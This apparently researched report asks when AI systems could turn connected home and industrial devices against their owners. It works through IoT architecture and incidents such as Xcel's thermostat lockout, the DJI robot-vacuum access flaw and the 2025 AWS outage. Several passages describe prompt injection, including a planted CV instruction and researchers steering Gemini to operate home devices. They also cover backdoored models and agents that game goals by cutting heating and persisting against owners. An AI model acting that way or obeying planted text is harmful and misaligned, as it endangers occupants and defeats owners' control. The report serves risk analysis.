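# When could an AI system turn networked home and industrial devices against their owners?

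## What would have to be true for an AI system to turn devices against their owners?

A connected device is a physical object with a small computer and a network link inside it. Examples include thermostats controlled by phone, robot vacuum cleaners, doorbell cameras, electronic locks and supermarket refrigeration units. Together, such devices are called the Internet of Things (IoT). Software can switch many of them on and off from the other side of the world, and AI systems have begun to operate that software. An AI system might therefore command large numbers of devices against their owners, for example by cutting the heating in winter or letting stored food spoil. This could happen only if several separate conditions involving devices, networks and AI models were all met.

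### From a phone to a thermostat

*IoT Definitions* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an IoT device as one with at least one part that interacts directly with the physical world and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The physical part can be a sensor, which only measures, or an actuator, which changes something, such as a heater, lock, valve or motor. A thermometer cannot make a house cold by itself, but a false reading from one can cause a heater to shut down.

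Most devices also rely on other parts. A controller, the small computer inside, compares what the sensor measures with a target and drives the actuator. A hub, which may be a box on a shelf or a program on a home computer, links several devices in one building. Outside the building, the maker's server relays commands, sends out new software and holds the owner's account, which records who may command which device. NIST describes the same arrangement in more abstract terms, which ExecutiveGov summarised: a sensor, a communication channel, an aggregator that gathers the readings, an outside computing service, and a decision trigger that helps determine whether to act. Anyone who can access the decision trigger can also control the actuator.

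Suppose someone on a train taps "heat" in an app to warm her house before she arrives. The app sends the request over the internet to the maker's server, along with an access token, a string of characters that the app received when the owner first gave it permission. For Google's Nest thermostats, outside developers' apps go through Google's *Smart Device Management API*, an interface that requires the token with every request and passes the command on to an "authorized device". The thermostat's controller then changes its mode to heating, compares the target with the room temperature (which is measured at the device, according to Google's guide for developers) and signals the boiler to fire. The same command can also turn the thermostat off. A program that holds the token can do whatever the app can do, without a person touching a screen.

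Some homes control their devices without going through the maker's server. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, distinguish a cloud arrangement, in which decisions and commands pass through outside servers, from a local one, in which machines in the building coordinate the work, and a hybrid of the two. They built a local system and used it daily. Three AI-driven programs, on a desktop computer, a phone and a mini PC, controlled five lights, three switches, a camera and a few sensors and audio devices. Across 150 timed commands to switch a light, an average of about 0.117 seconds passed between a program sending its message and the system confirming the change. They put the time a door lock needs to move at about half a second. An owner can't step in that quickly and can only reverse the action afterwards. Local control did not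 make the system safe, because the home's message service accepted all four kinds of illegitimate command that Zhan and colleagues tried.

### Who may command a device

Factories, utilities and large buildings run on operational technology (OT), meaning computers that control physical processes rather than handle documents and payroll. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines OT broadly, as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. Examples in NIST's glossary entry *operational technology* (2016) include industrial control, transport, building automation and door-access systems. Read literally, the definition also covers a home thermostat. It is more useful to distinguish devices by what depends on them and who looks after them. Unlike a thermostat in a flat, the controller of a district heating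 plant serves thousands of people, and the plant has staff, procedures and safety requirements that a household lacks.

People and companies other than a device's owner may be able to control it. A tenant may use a thermostat that the landlord bought. The maker keeps some control after the sale. A Nest thermostat in Off mode stays online and can download new software automatically, according to Google's *Nest thermostat Off mode*. A service operator, such as an electricity company, may also have some control. On a hot day in late August 2022, the Colorado utility Xcel locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. The customers had volunteered to give Xcel some control over their air conditioning in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. It was the first time in the scheme's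 six years that they couldn't override it. One man found the thermostat in his partner's house stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

Xcel acted against the wishes of the people in those houses that afternoon, but under an agreement its customers had accepted. The episode is therefore a poor example of devices turned against their owners, though it does show how much power an owner can sign away without thinking about it. The man in his partner's house said nobody had told him a lockout was possible.

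He had no idea this could happen, and he said he had not signed up to lose that much control. Consent of this kind comes in degrees. A command is clearly against the owner only when she has not agreed to it and would refuse it if asked.

### Agents, planted instructions, botnets and worms

An agent is an AI model that has tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions", sometimes with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that explains how to bleed a radiator is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when someone gives it a thermostat's access token and a standing instruction to keep the bills down.

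Unlike ordinary programs, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the application. Databases once had a similar flaw, which programmers learned to fix by keeping instructions and data strictly apart. A language model doesn't separate the two, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, only reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. The possible damage depends on what the agent's tools can do. An attacker might get only a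 bad summary from an agent that can just summarise email, but could leave a house cold through one that also controls the heating.

Botnets and worms are older tools of ordinary computer crime, and neither requires AI. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. An attacker may use a worm to break into devices and add them to a botnet.

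### The five conditions

For an AI system to turn devices against their owners, five conditions must be met at the same time. The system must have *access*, meaning that its commands reach the devices and the devices carry them out. It must be capable of *coordination*, directing many devices to one end. The commands must have a *physical effect* that matters. The effect must have *persistence*, meaning that owners cannot quickly undo it. Finally, there must be a *purpose*, meaning that someone or something directs the devices against their owners. If any condition is missing, the scenario is milder.

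The most obvious condition is access to the device. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a syndicated New York Times column, describes a San Francisco man who bought a mechanical thermostat for about $25 after a fault in his Nest. An AI system could not control that mechanical thermostat, however capable or malicious the system was, because the thermostat has no network interface.

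Freezing a town by attacking its heaters would also require coordination. Suppose an intruder has lasting control of ten thousand heaters but must operate each one separately and can shut off only a few a day. Each household that loses heat can call a heating engineer or borrow a fan heater from a neighbour, so the town copes as it would with a run of ordinary breakdowns.

A command can fail to have its intended physical effect even when the device accepts it. If the intruder switched off every Nest thermostat on a street and kept them off, the residents would be uncomfortable, but their pipes should not freeze. According to Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures*, the thermostat turns the heating back on when the house falls to a set minimum temperature, even in Off mode, and Google enables this by default. However, the owner can change the minimum in the app, so anyone who takes over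 her whole account may be able to change it too.

During the attacks on European food retailers' refrigeration in autumn 2026, the attacker failed to keep control of the system in an Athens butcher's shop. A technician regained control within two hours and the meat was unaffected, according to Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again*.

An AI system would need a purpose to turn devices against their owners, because purpose separates an attack from an accident. In January 2016 Nest thermostats across the United States drained their batteries and stopped working in cold weather. A columnist whose account NDTV carried had set his to 70 degrees Fahrenheit (21°C) and woke at four in the morning to find his baby's room at 64 (18°C). Nest traced the fault to a December software update that had lain dormant for about two weeks. The company had access to the thermostats,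 one update reached a large number of homes, the houses got cold, and some customers faced a nine-step repair that included taking the thermostat off the wall and charging it for more than an hour. Only purpose was missing. A system has a purpose in this sense if it steers the devices towards an end and keeps steering when the owners resist, whether or not it has malice or an inner life. An agent with the goal of a cold house might look for another way to cool it after the customer had fixed the thermostat, which a bug would not do.

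### A house without heating in January, by three routes

Access can come about in three ways, and a single house is enough to illustrate them.

An AI system may have the owner's permission to control a device. If an owner links an AI assistant to her thermostat so that it can manage the temperature, the assistant receives an access token. It could then switch the thermostat off on a January night without breaking into anything. The manufacturer's server would receive a valid token and a permitted command, so the misuse would be hard for the manufacturer to detect. Her permission covers only her own devices, though, so this route has a narrow reach.

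The next route is control of a central service, which can work even if the owner has never heard of the AI system. Whoever controls the maker's server, or the system that prepares its updates, can send the same instruction to the owner's thermostat and to every other one that relies on that server. The Nest failure of 2016 shows how far one faulty update can spread. Nest said that it had fixed the problem for 99.5 percent of customers, but a thermostat that needs charging by hand can only be fixed by someone in the house. Sending a bad update to a million homes takes hardly more work than sending it to one, whereas the work of repairing thermostats by hand grows in proportion to their number.

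The last route is breaking into either the devices in the house or something the house depends on. In January 2024, attackers disrupted a municipal heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, that supplied over 600 apartment buildings, according to *Intelligence Brief*, a report by the industrial security firm Dragos. They did not need to access the thermostats in people's flats because they had reached the plant that made the heat. Residents lost their heating, and recovery took almost two days, as SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating* reported.

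The Lviv attack came close to meeting all five conditions at once, if two days without heating in a Ukrainian January counts as persistence, as it reasonably does. The combination is therefore realistic, but the attack doesn't show whether an AI system could supply the access, coordination and purpose itself.

### Shared servers, shared flaws and the four scales

An AI system could reach many devices through a shared server or a shared flaw, even if the devices never communicated with one another. In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He extracted the token that proved he owned it, and DJI's servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries, connected only through a common server (Lichtenberg, 2026). He could see through their cameras. Keller adds that he did not need to hack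 the servers, and that he reported the fault to DJI, which had closed it by 11 February. Common flaws can also expose devices at unrelated businesses, such as the shops in the 2026 refrigeration attacks, many of which had old controllers with known weaknesses. Experts saw no evidence of AI in those attacks.

How much an AI system would need depends on how many devices are in question, and of what kinds. It helps to keep four scales apart:

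- One home, such as the household that Zhan and colleagues automated.
- One maker's or operator's fleet, such as DJI's vacuum cleaners or the thermostats in Xcel's scheme.
- A mixed population of devices from many makers.
- Several sectors of the economy at once, for instance heating, food storage and transport.

Moving from one home to a fleet can add almost no coordination work, because the maker has already built a server that commands every unit. A mixed population is harder to coordinate because its devices use different servers, tokens and commands, which the attacker must link together. Common standards reduce that work somewhat. Dragos, for example, describes Modbus, the protocol that the Lviv malware used, as common across all industrial sectors. Across several sectors, persistence may become easier even as everything else gets harder, because repair crews themselves need heat, fuel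 and transport. Evidence from one scale therefore applies poorly to the next. For example, an assistant that turns off the lights in one flat has demonstrated access, but this is very little evidence about coordination across a city.

### Whose purpose is it?

News reports often describe three different situations as AI taking over devices. In one, a person uses AI as a tool. Azdoufal had an AI coding assistant help him work out how his vacuum cleaner communicated with DJI's servers, so AI contributed to the access, but the aim was his own and harmless. The assistant might have done much the same work for a burglar.

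In another case, an outsider hijacks an assistant that the owner trusts. The assistant already has permission to control the devices, and the outsider plants text that tells it what to do with them. Researchers used this method to make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone built into it in advance, also fits this case because someone other than the owner directs how it uses the owner's permission.

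The remaining case is an AI system acting on its own, with no outsider involved and no instruction to do harm. NIST's 2026 request treats this as a separate category of risk, in which models that nobody has tampered with pursue misaligned objectives or exhibit specification gaming, meaning they satisfy the wording of a goal in a way its author never wanted. For example, an agent told to minimise a heating bill could do so by turning off the heating in January. The request distinguishes this from human misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which it places outside its scope.

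What an incident can prove depends on who decided to attack the devices' owners. If a criminal breaks into a heating plant with an AI model's help, the incident is evidence about the model's skill, but not about what the model would do on its own. If someone hijacks an AI assistant, the incident shows that the assistant's permissions were too wide or its defences too weak. Only a case where an AI agent turns devices against their owners without anyone telling it to, either openly or through instructions planted in text it reads, is direct evidence about whether AI systems would choose to do this on their own.

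## How connected are homes and businesses, and who can already command many devices at once?

The world had about 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, according to figures from the market-research firm IoT Analytics reported in *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* (Salivio, 2026). Enterprises had 45 percent of them, or roughly 9.5 billion, and consumers had the other 11.6 billion. The total is a poor guide to danger because it includes price labels and water meters along with boilers and door locks. It also doesn't show who commands the devices. One bad instruction could turn a thousand heaters against their owners if a single server controls them all, but this would be hard to do if each heater had separate controls.

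### What the counts include

IoT Analytics counted 18.5 billion connected devices in 2024 and forecast 39 billion for 2030, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), which reproduces the firm's own text. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025 to 48 billion in 2035* (2026) gives almost the same total for 2025 as IoT Analytics does. It attributes almost 60 percent of its 21 billion to consumers, while IoT Analytics' figures imply 55 percent.

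The two firms disagree about how many devices connect through mobile-phone networks. IoT Analytics puts them at 22 percent of the total, which would be about 4.6 billion, while Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion. These should be the easiest devices to count, since each network operator knows how many it serves. A gap of nearly two to one suggests that the firms define the IoT differently and that the close match between their totals is partly luck.

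In *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, Saunders (2026) gives a much smaller figure of just over 4 billion IoT connections worldwide in 2025. Her report for the consultancy Analysys Mason is about the revenue that telecoms operators earn from connections. They earn nothing extra from a lamp on its owner's Wi-Fi, so her figure presumably leaves out most home devices. She puts two thirds of the connections in China, compared with 35 percent in Transforma Insights' wider count.

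For household devices, then, 12 billion is a reasonable round number and 4 billion is an answer to a different question.

### How many of them can act

Published counts group devices by radio type, industry and type of owner, but not by whether they can heat, lock or move something. That ability is what matters here, so the share of devices that have it must be estimated from separate figures.

Many connected devices only send data. Saunders counts 240 million utility connections outside China, which usually carry small, occasional messages such as meter readings or fault alerts. Tracking tags, which occasionally transmit their location, make up more than a tenth of connections outside China. Cars account for 400 million connections. A car has actuators, but its mobile link may carry only video or navigation data, and the number of connections doesn't show which cars would accept a driving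 command from outside.

The largest groups in Transforma Insights' forecast for 2035 are electronic shelf labels, which show prices in shops, and audio and video equipment such as televisions and smart speakers, at over 6 billion devices. Setting every shelf label to the wrong price would disrupt a shop but leave nobody cold or hungry. Building automation and building lighting come to over 3 billion devices each, together more than an eighth of the 48 billion the firm expects. Those two groups probably hold many of the actuators, though they also include plenty of sensors, and other groups contain actuators too. If the proportion is similar today, a few billion devices can change something physical, and a great many of those are lamps. This is a rough guess from a forecast and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

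Data on homes is even more limited. Parks Associates, a research firm, estimated that 54 million US households had at least one smart home device in 2020, according to Popular Science. That estimate is six years old and would include homes with only a doorbell camera. It doesn't separately count homes with heating, locks or ovens that can be controlled from outside the home.

In Colorado in 2022, 22,000 of the utility Xcel's 1.3 million electric customers, or about 1.7 percent, belonged to a program that let it adjust their thermostats, Boston 25 News reported. That is an exact count of the homes Xcel could command, but more homes must have had connected thermostats, because joining was voluntary. Even local figures like this are hard to find for locks and ovens.

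### Why command collects in a few places

A phone on a train cannot normally open a connection straight to a vacuum cleaner in a living room, because the home's router blocks it. Instead, the vacuum cleaner usually opens a connection to its maker's server and keeps it open, so that the server can relay the phone's commands. Because customers wanted an app that works away from home, the maker has an open connection to every working unit it has sold.

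According to Salivio, fewer than 1 percent of IoT connections include what IoT Analytics calls a true edge AI component, meaning AI that runs on or near the device. Chipmakers are trying to raise that share. For now, when a device does something clever, a computer somewhere else has usually made the decision, and that computer may be making decisions for many other devices too.

A server with so many open connections must check who sent each command (authentication) and whether that person may command that particular device (authorisation). A server that skips authentication lets in strangers. If it skips only authorisation, any customer could command any other customer's device.

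Device makers, utilities that run energy-saving schemes and companies that manage buildings can already command many devices at once. Mobile operators can cut off the devices on their networks, but carrying messages does not by itself let them write valid commands. Five operators managed 83 percent of the world's cellular IoT connections in 2024, and China Mobile alone had 44 percent, according to IoT Business News.

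The number of automated systems that can command many devices at once is likely to grow in businesses. Salivio reports that industrial software makers are moving from programs that display information to agents that coordinate work and trigger actions across several sites. IoT Analytics, which sells research to this industry and so has some reason to be enthusiastic about the change, also says that customers will need new forms of governance, because a system that starts actions brings safety problems that a monitoring screen does not.

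### The DJI vacuum cleaners

Using his DJI Romo robot vacuum, Sammy Azdoufal found that a DJI server identified him correctly but did not check which devices he owned. His AI coding assistant, Claude Code, saved him work, but DJI was responsible for the flaw.

The best account of what Azdoufal could do is The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed thousands of them*, because its reporter asked for a live demonstration. When Azdoufal started his program, machines began to appear on a map of the world. Each sent a message about every three seconds, giving its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, the distance it had covered and the obstacles it had met. After nine minutes the program had listed 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 messages. He had access to more than 10,000 devices, counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same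 servers.

The reporter suspected that the AI assistant might have invented the machines, so he asked a colleague who had been reviewing a Romo to share its 14-digit serial number. With only that number, Azdoufal, who was in another country, could tell that the Romo was in the colleague's living room with 80 percent battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the home.

Azdoufal told The Verge that he could drive other people's vacuum cleaners and look and listen through them, and that he had tried this with a friend. He could not do it to the colleague's machine on the day of the demonstration, because DJI had already closed that form of access after he and The Verge reported it. He did show the reporter the video from his own machine without entering its security PIN. Gonzague Dambricourt, a French technology executive, said that a limited version of the program had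 let him watch the camera feed from his own Romo before he had paired the machine with an app.

The evidence is strong that one person could read data from thousands of homes. He could plausibly have driven thousands of machines at once, but the evidence for that is his word and a small test, and no outside observer saw a stranger's vacuum cleaner move.

DJI's account differs from Azdoufal's on several points. The company says it found the fault itself in an internal review in late January, which Azdoufal doesn't believe. It described the fault as "a backend permission validation issue" that created a theoretical possibility of unauthorised access to live video. It said that actual cases were extremely rare and that, with a handful of possible exceptions, they involved security researchers testing their own devices.

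DJI's statement is about video, so it can be true even though the reporter saw many status messages and a map of a colleague's rooms. Someone who read only that statement would not know how much other data was accessible.

The two sides also disagreed about encryption, and each made a valid point. DJI said that its vacuum cleaners had always encrypted the data they sent to the server. Azdoufal replied that encryption only protects data in transit, so anyone the server lets in can read the messages. DJI also gave assurances that it stored data on servers in the United States, but the security researcher Kevin Finisterre objected that a server's location does not stop employees in China from accessing it. Azdoufal, who was in Barcelona, had seen devices in other regions.

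DJI's spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue a week earlier, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of machines still sending him data. DJI later said that its first update, on 8 February, had not reached every part of its service, and that another on 10 February had completed the fix. By the morning after the demonstration, Azdoufal's program could no longer find any machines, including his own. He says that other faults remain, one of them so serious that The Verge chose not to describe it.

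A great advantage of the repair was that DJI made it centrally, so owners didn't have to do anything. The same open connection that gave one customer access to thousands of machines let the company shut him out of all of them overnight. A central service gives this power to whoever controls it, which in February 2026 was still DJI. If an intruder had taken over the servers or locked out the company's engineers, owners would have been in a much worse position.

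Other companies' robot vacuums have had faults like DJI's. According to The Verge, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 and used them to chase pets and shout racist slurs. That incident is better evidence of hostile physical control than the Romo case. In 2025, South Korean agencies reported that machines from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal had flaws that exposed camera images or photos. Samsung and LG machines did well in the same tests, so such faults are avoidable.

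### The thermostats that Xcel locked

Nobody meant to give Azdoufal his access, but Xcel's customers had agreed to the access that the company used in its lockout. Calma dates the lockout to 30 August 2022 in a report for The Verge.

The usual figure of 22,000 locked thermostats is best treated as a maximum. According to Denver7, Xcel confirmed that 22,000 enrolled customers lost control of their thermostats for hours. Boston 25 News gives 22,000 as the scheme's entire membership and says only that the company locked the thermostats of "thousands". Either Xcel locked every member's thermostat, or someone mistook the total membership for the number of customers locked out.

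Xcel's reason was a shortage of electricity. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, told Denver7 that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. Thousands of air conditioners together make a difference to a power grid. Coordinating them was simple because Xcel had one group of customers under one agreement and gave them all the same instruction.

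Xcel could take away customers' ability to override its adjustments. Customers had been able to refuse them for six years, and many probably didn't realize that this depended on the company's permission rather than on the device itself. Whoever can command a device remotely may also be able to disable the owner's override, and the owner may not find out until she tries to use it.

Romine described the discomfort as short and the scheme as very helpful. Tony Talarico, who was among those locked out, said an emergency to him meant danger to "life, limb" or something like a massive wildfire. Either way, the episode shows that a company could use an ordinary commercial system, as its designers intended, to hold thousands of homes for hours at a temperature their occupants disliked and tried to change.

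### The Amazon outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disabled devices from several makers on the same night, without anyone commanding them. AWS rents computing and storage to other companies, many of which run their apps and servers on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) traces the fault to a defect in the company's own software.

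The defect was in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name into the numerical address a computer needs. At AWS, one program regularly produced lists of addresses for DynamoDB, a large database service. AWS ran three independent copies of a second program to apply those lists, so that the failure of one copy would not matter.

That night one copy fell far behind. While it was still working through an old list, another copy put a newer list into force and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, because it relied on an out-of-date check that its list was the latest. The clean-up deleted the old list as obsolete, although it was now the one in force. This left the database with no address, and the automation could not repair the damage.

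The event began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, nearly 3 a.m. on the US East Coast. Engineers restored the addresses by hand in just over two and a half hours, but by then other AWS services that relied on the database had developed problems of their own. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day, more than fourteen hours after it began, but its staff did not finish restoring some customers' data systems until about 4 a.m. the day after that.

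The AWS account covers Amazon's business services but not household devices, so evidence about those comes from customers and makers. Users complained on an outage-tracking website that Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa smart speakers, both Amazon products, had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). These complaints show that some devices failed, but not how many.

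Heated and cooled beds from Eight Sleep malfunctioned during the AWS outage. One customer quoted in *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* could accept losing the automatic adjustment while the company's servers were down, but found it unacceptable that he couldn't change the temperature from beside the bed either. Another customer was stuck on an incline, and some woke up drenched in sweat. The article says that alarms failed to go off, while Newser's *AWS Outage Made Smart Bed Owners Sweat* (2025), drawing on the Washington Post, says that loud alarms woke people and lights flashed. Both may be right, since a device that has lost its server can fail in more than one way.

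Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised, and the beds were working again by 6 p.m. Eastern time, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating*. The company also promised a way to control the beds locally.

In the AWS outage, a missing address stopped commands from reaching the beds. It couldn't create new commands, and nobody chose which beds would be too hot, so the outage doesn't show that whoever controls AWS controls the beds. An attacker who could cause this kind of outage would leave each device in whatever state it happened to fall into. A doorbell would go silent, while a heater's behavior would depend on how the maker designed it to respond to a lost connection.

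The outage shows how much device makers rely on the same servers. A customer who buys a speaker from one company and a bed from another has no reason to expect both to fail in the same minute. A button on the device that works without a server would have prevented most of the bed owners' trouble, and it would be just as useful against an intruder.

### How far the platforms have joined different makers' devices

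DJI's vacuum cleaners and Xcel's thermostats were each a single fleet, the second of the four scales. Amazon's outage affected a mixed population of devices, and it reached several sectors of the economy because it also hit apps for payments, games and restaurants. However, it only cut off service. Directing a mixed population requires a system that can send each maker's device a command it accepts. Home platforms such as Apple Home, Google Home, Amazon Alexa and Samsung SmartThings are built to do this.

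Apple, Amazon, Google, Samsung and others developed Matter, a standard that lets devices from different makers communicate inside the home without a cloud connection. It dates from October 2022, according to Clubic's *Matter a tenu ses promesses* (2026). It now covers most of the main types of household device, including thermostats, locks, ovens, refrigerators, smoke alarms and electric car chargers, according to Tuohy's *Will Matter finally be able to do what it should have always done?* Matter therefore covers most of the household actuators that would be important in an attack.

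It is unclear how many such devices people own. Clubic counts more than 750 certified products and *Matter Smart Home 2026* (2026), from the German site digital-magazin.de, counts more than 1,000, but both figures are for models, not units sold. Prices have fallen, and the German article mentions an Ikea motion sensor for under ten euros, one of more than 20 new Matter products from that company. According to matter-smarthome, Samsung has been building a Thread border router, which connects low-power devices to the rest of the home network, into more of its own products. The German article says these now range from televisions to refrigerators, so a family can acquire a border router when it replaces its fridge.

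The standard connects platforms less completely than the marketing suggests. Each platform sets up its own private network in the home, called a fabric. A lamp can belong to several fabrics and take commands from all of them, but the owner has to share it from one platform to the next, which Tuohy calls cumbersome. The standard requires a device to support at least five fabrics, and Apple Home takes up two of them, according to matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6*. A lamp that supports only five and is already connected to Apple Home, Google Home, Alexa and the independent platform Home Assistant has no room for Samsung's platform.

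The Connectivity Standards Alliance, which maintains Matter, tried to fix this in 2024 by introducing a way for platforms to synchronise their fabrics after the owner consents once. In 2026 matter-smarthome still could not name a platform that did so. Tuohy recalls learning when Matter launched that the platform companies had not wanted a single shared network. They compete with one another, and customers who can easily leave are worth less to them.

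The latest attempt, version 1.6 of the standard, came in June 2026. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes its Joint Fabric feature, which lets several platforms run one shared network in the home. The owner adds a device once and every authorised platform can command it. Tuohy, who has waited four years for something like this, is not hopeful that it will be adopted quickly. The Alliance leaves the timing to makers and platforms. Support for the earlier version 1.5, which added cameras, was still limited in July 2026, when a platform called Homey became one of the few certified for it, according to Wilmot (2026), in *Homey just became one of the few smart home platforms certified for Matter 1.5*.

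If Joint Fabric did spread, an intruder who captured any one of a home's authorised platforms would gain access to every device on the shared network. Today he might find the lock only on Apple's fabric and the oven only on Google's. More people would also have access. The Alliance recommends the feature for newly built homes that change hands and for professionally managed properties, and CableLabs (2026), a research body that helped develop it, says that platforms can share the running of a network temporarily or permanently. If everyone forgot to end a builder's temporary access, he could still turn off the heating. But the owner could remove him without setting up any device again, which is harder when every device keeps its own list of who can control it.

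Version 1.6 also adds a feature that works in the owner's favour. Until now, platforms have sent commands to thermostats, which carried them out. With Thermostat Suggestions, a platform can instead propose a change with a time limit, and the thermostat checks it against the owner's preferences and recent adjustments. If the owner has just turned the heating up by hand, the thermostat can decline an automatic request to turn it down and report why. This protects against a mistaken program more than a hostile one, because the Alliance's announcement does not remove direct commands and, as matter-smarthome points out, each maker decides how its thermostat evaluates suggestions. The feature might not have helped Xcel's customers much either, since one of the Alliance's examples is a thermostat that stops another platform from overriding a utility's energy-saving event.

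A Matter network covers only one household, and because its devices can communicate locally, a home that uses it well depends less on makers' servers than the Eight Sleep owners did. Anyone trying to command devices of many brands across a city would have to go through the platform companies, whose accounts and servers already reach large numbers of homes and, within each, devices from many makers. Someone who could issue commands from inside such a company would not need different ones for each brand of thermostat, because Matter provides a common set. They would have the same central command that DJI and Xcel have over their fleets, but over locks, ovens and heating together. The platform companies guard this access closely, and none of the three incidents involved anything close to it. However, the companies have begun to let AI assistants use it, one household at a time and with the owner's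 permission.

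## What can an AI assistant do with a home it is allowed to control?

An AI assistant with the owner's permission to control her home already has the access it would need to turn the devices against her. How much harm it could do depends on which devices the platform lets it operate and whose instructions it ends up following.

### How a language model turns on a heater

A language model only produces text, so another program must turn that text into action. One such program is Home Assistant, free software that people run on a computer at home. According to its developer guide, it sends the model the owner's request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, what it does and which values it accepts.

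The model also needs to know what is in the house. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a typical description from *HomeBench*, a public collection of smart-home tests. In that description, the master bedroom has heating and a light that is on at brightness 65 out of 100. The model must use only the listed controls and return an error if someone asks for a device that isn't there.

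Suppose the owner says the bedroom is too bright. The model replies with a structured command, a line of text in a fixed format that names the tool, the light and a new brightness, such as 30. Home Assistant checks that the tool accepts these values, carries out the command and returns the result to the model. The model can then send another command or tell the owner it has finished. The sample code in the developers' guide allows up to ten such rounds per request.

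This check would catch a brightness of 400, but it would allow a command to turn off the heating whether the idea came from the owner, a misunderstanding or a line in an email. Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and Home Assistant treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. But these labels are meant to help the model decide when to use a tool, so any protection they provide depends on the model's judgement.

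Older voice assistants needed the owner to name a device and an action. With Google's first Gemini extension for the home, in November 2024, the owner could say that the sun was too bright in the living room and the blinds would close, according to Android Police's *Google Home extension for Gemini rolling out widely for users*. When a request doesn't name a device, the model has to choose one. *Trail* (2026) reproduces prompts from an earlier system, Sasha, in which the model makes this choice in a separate step by narrowing the full list of appliances to those that could serve the request. This is convenient for the owner, but the model can choose the wrong device.

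### What Gemini for Home, Alexa+ and Home Assistant allow

Google launched Gemini for Home in October 2025, and it has replaced Google Assistant on the company's speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. It was still in early access in late November 2026, according to Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026). Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* lists 20 countries where people can use the voice assistant without a subscription. When one person opts in, that covers every eligible device in the home, including any added later, and everyone who lives there can use the assistant.

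By the spring of 2026, a user could tell Gemini to preheat the oven, set the humidity or clear the heating mode on the thermostats, according to Droid Life's *Another Google Home Update Brings Exciting New Features* (2026). Google has since let owners start household routines from what a camera detects, such as a parcel arriving, so a stranger on the doorstep can set off a routine, but only one the owner has already created.

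In November 2026, Google made the assistant less likely to guess which device a user means. If a command matches several devices, Gemini now asks a short question such as "Which bedroom?", according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026). Asking establishes which device the speaker meant, but not whether she has thought about the consequences or whether the command was hers.

Google has been stricter about doors. Android Police reported that the 2024 extension could control heaters, thermostats and power outlets, but not gates, cameras, locks, doors or garage doors. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google community specialist gave much the same answer in August 2025 to a user who could not open a garage door from a watch. Both statements concern the Gemini app. Google describes Gemini for Home as a separate assistant, so they don't establish what speakers running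 it may unlock. The restrictions were designed with burglars in mind and would not stop someone from using the thermostat to make a house cold.

Amazon made its assistant, Alexa+, widely available in the United States in February 2026. It can carry out multi-step tasks, including some that finish long after the conversation ends. Moz Thomas, an Amazon director, told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* that he had asked it to buy an electric guitar for his son if the price fell below a certain level. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Alexa+ just got a major free update* that Amazon was expanding the assistant's control of smart homes that July.

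Home Assistant leaves more of the decision to the owner. She can connect a model, such as one from OpenAI, and choose on a settings page which devices it can reach, according to Home Assistant's *OpenAI*. She must also switch on home control before the model can use scripts she has written, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*. A script can combine many actions, so one called "holiday mode" might turn off the heating and the lights at once. A wider set of tools gives the model access to everything in the system, but Home Assistant restricts these tools to administrators and does not offer them through the voice units around the house.

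The three platforms also differ in when a person must approve an action. Google said in 2025 that it requires explicit approval for potentially risky operations, including some that involve device control. It presumably doesn't ask each time someone wants a lamp on, since that would make the assistant tedious to use. Home Assistant's developer guide describes no approval step before the model's command is executed, so the main safeguard is the owner's choice of which devices the assistant can control. For Alexa+, it is unclear which device commands need additional confirmation.

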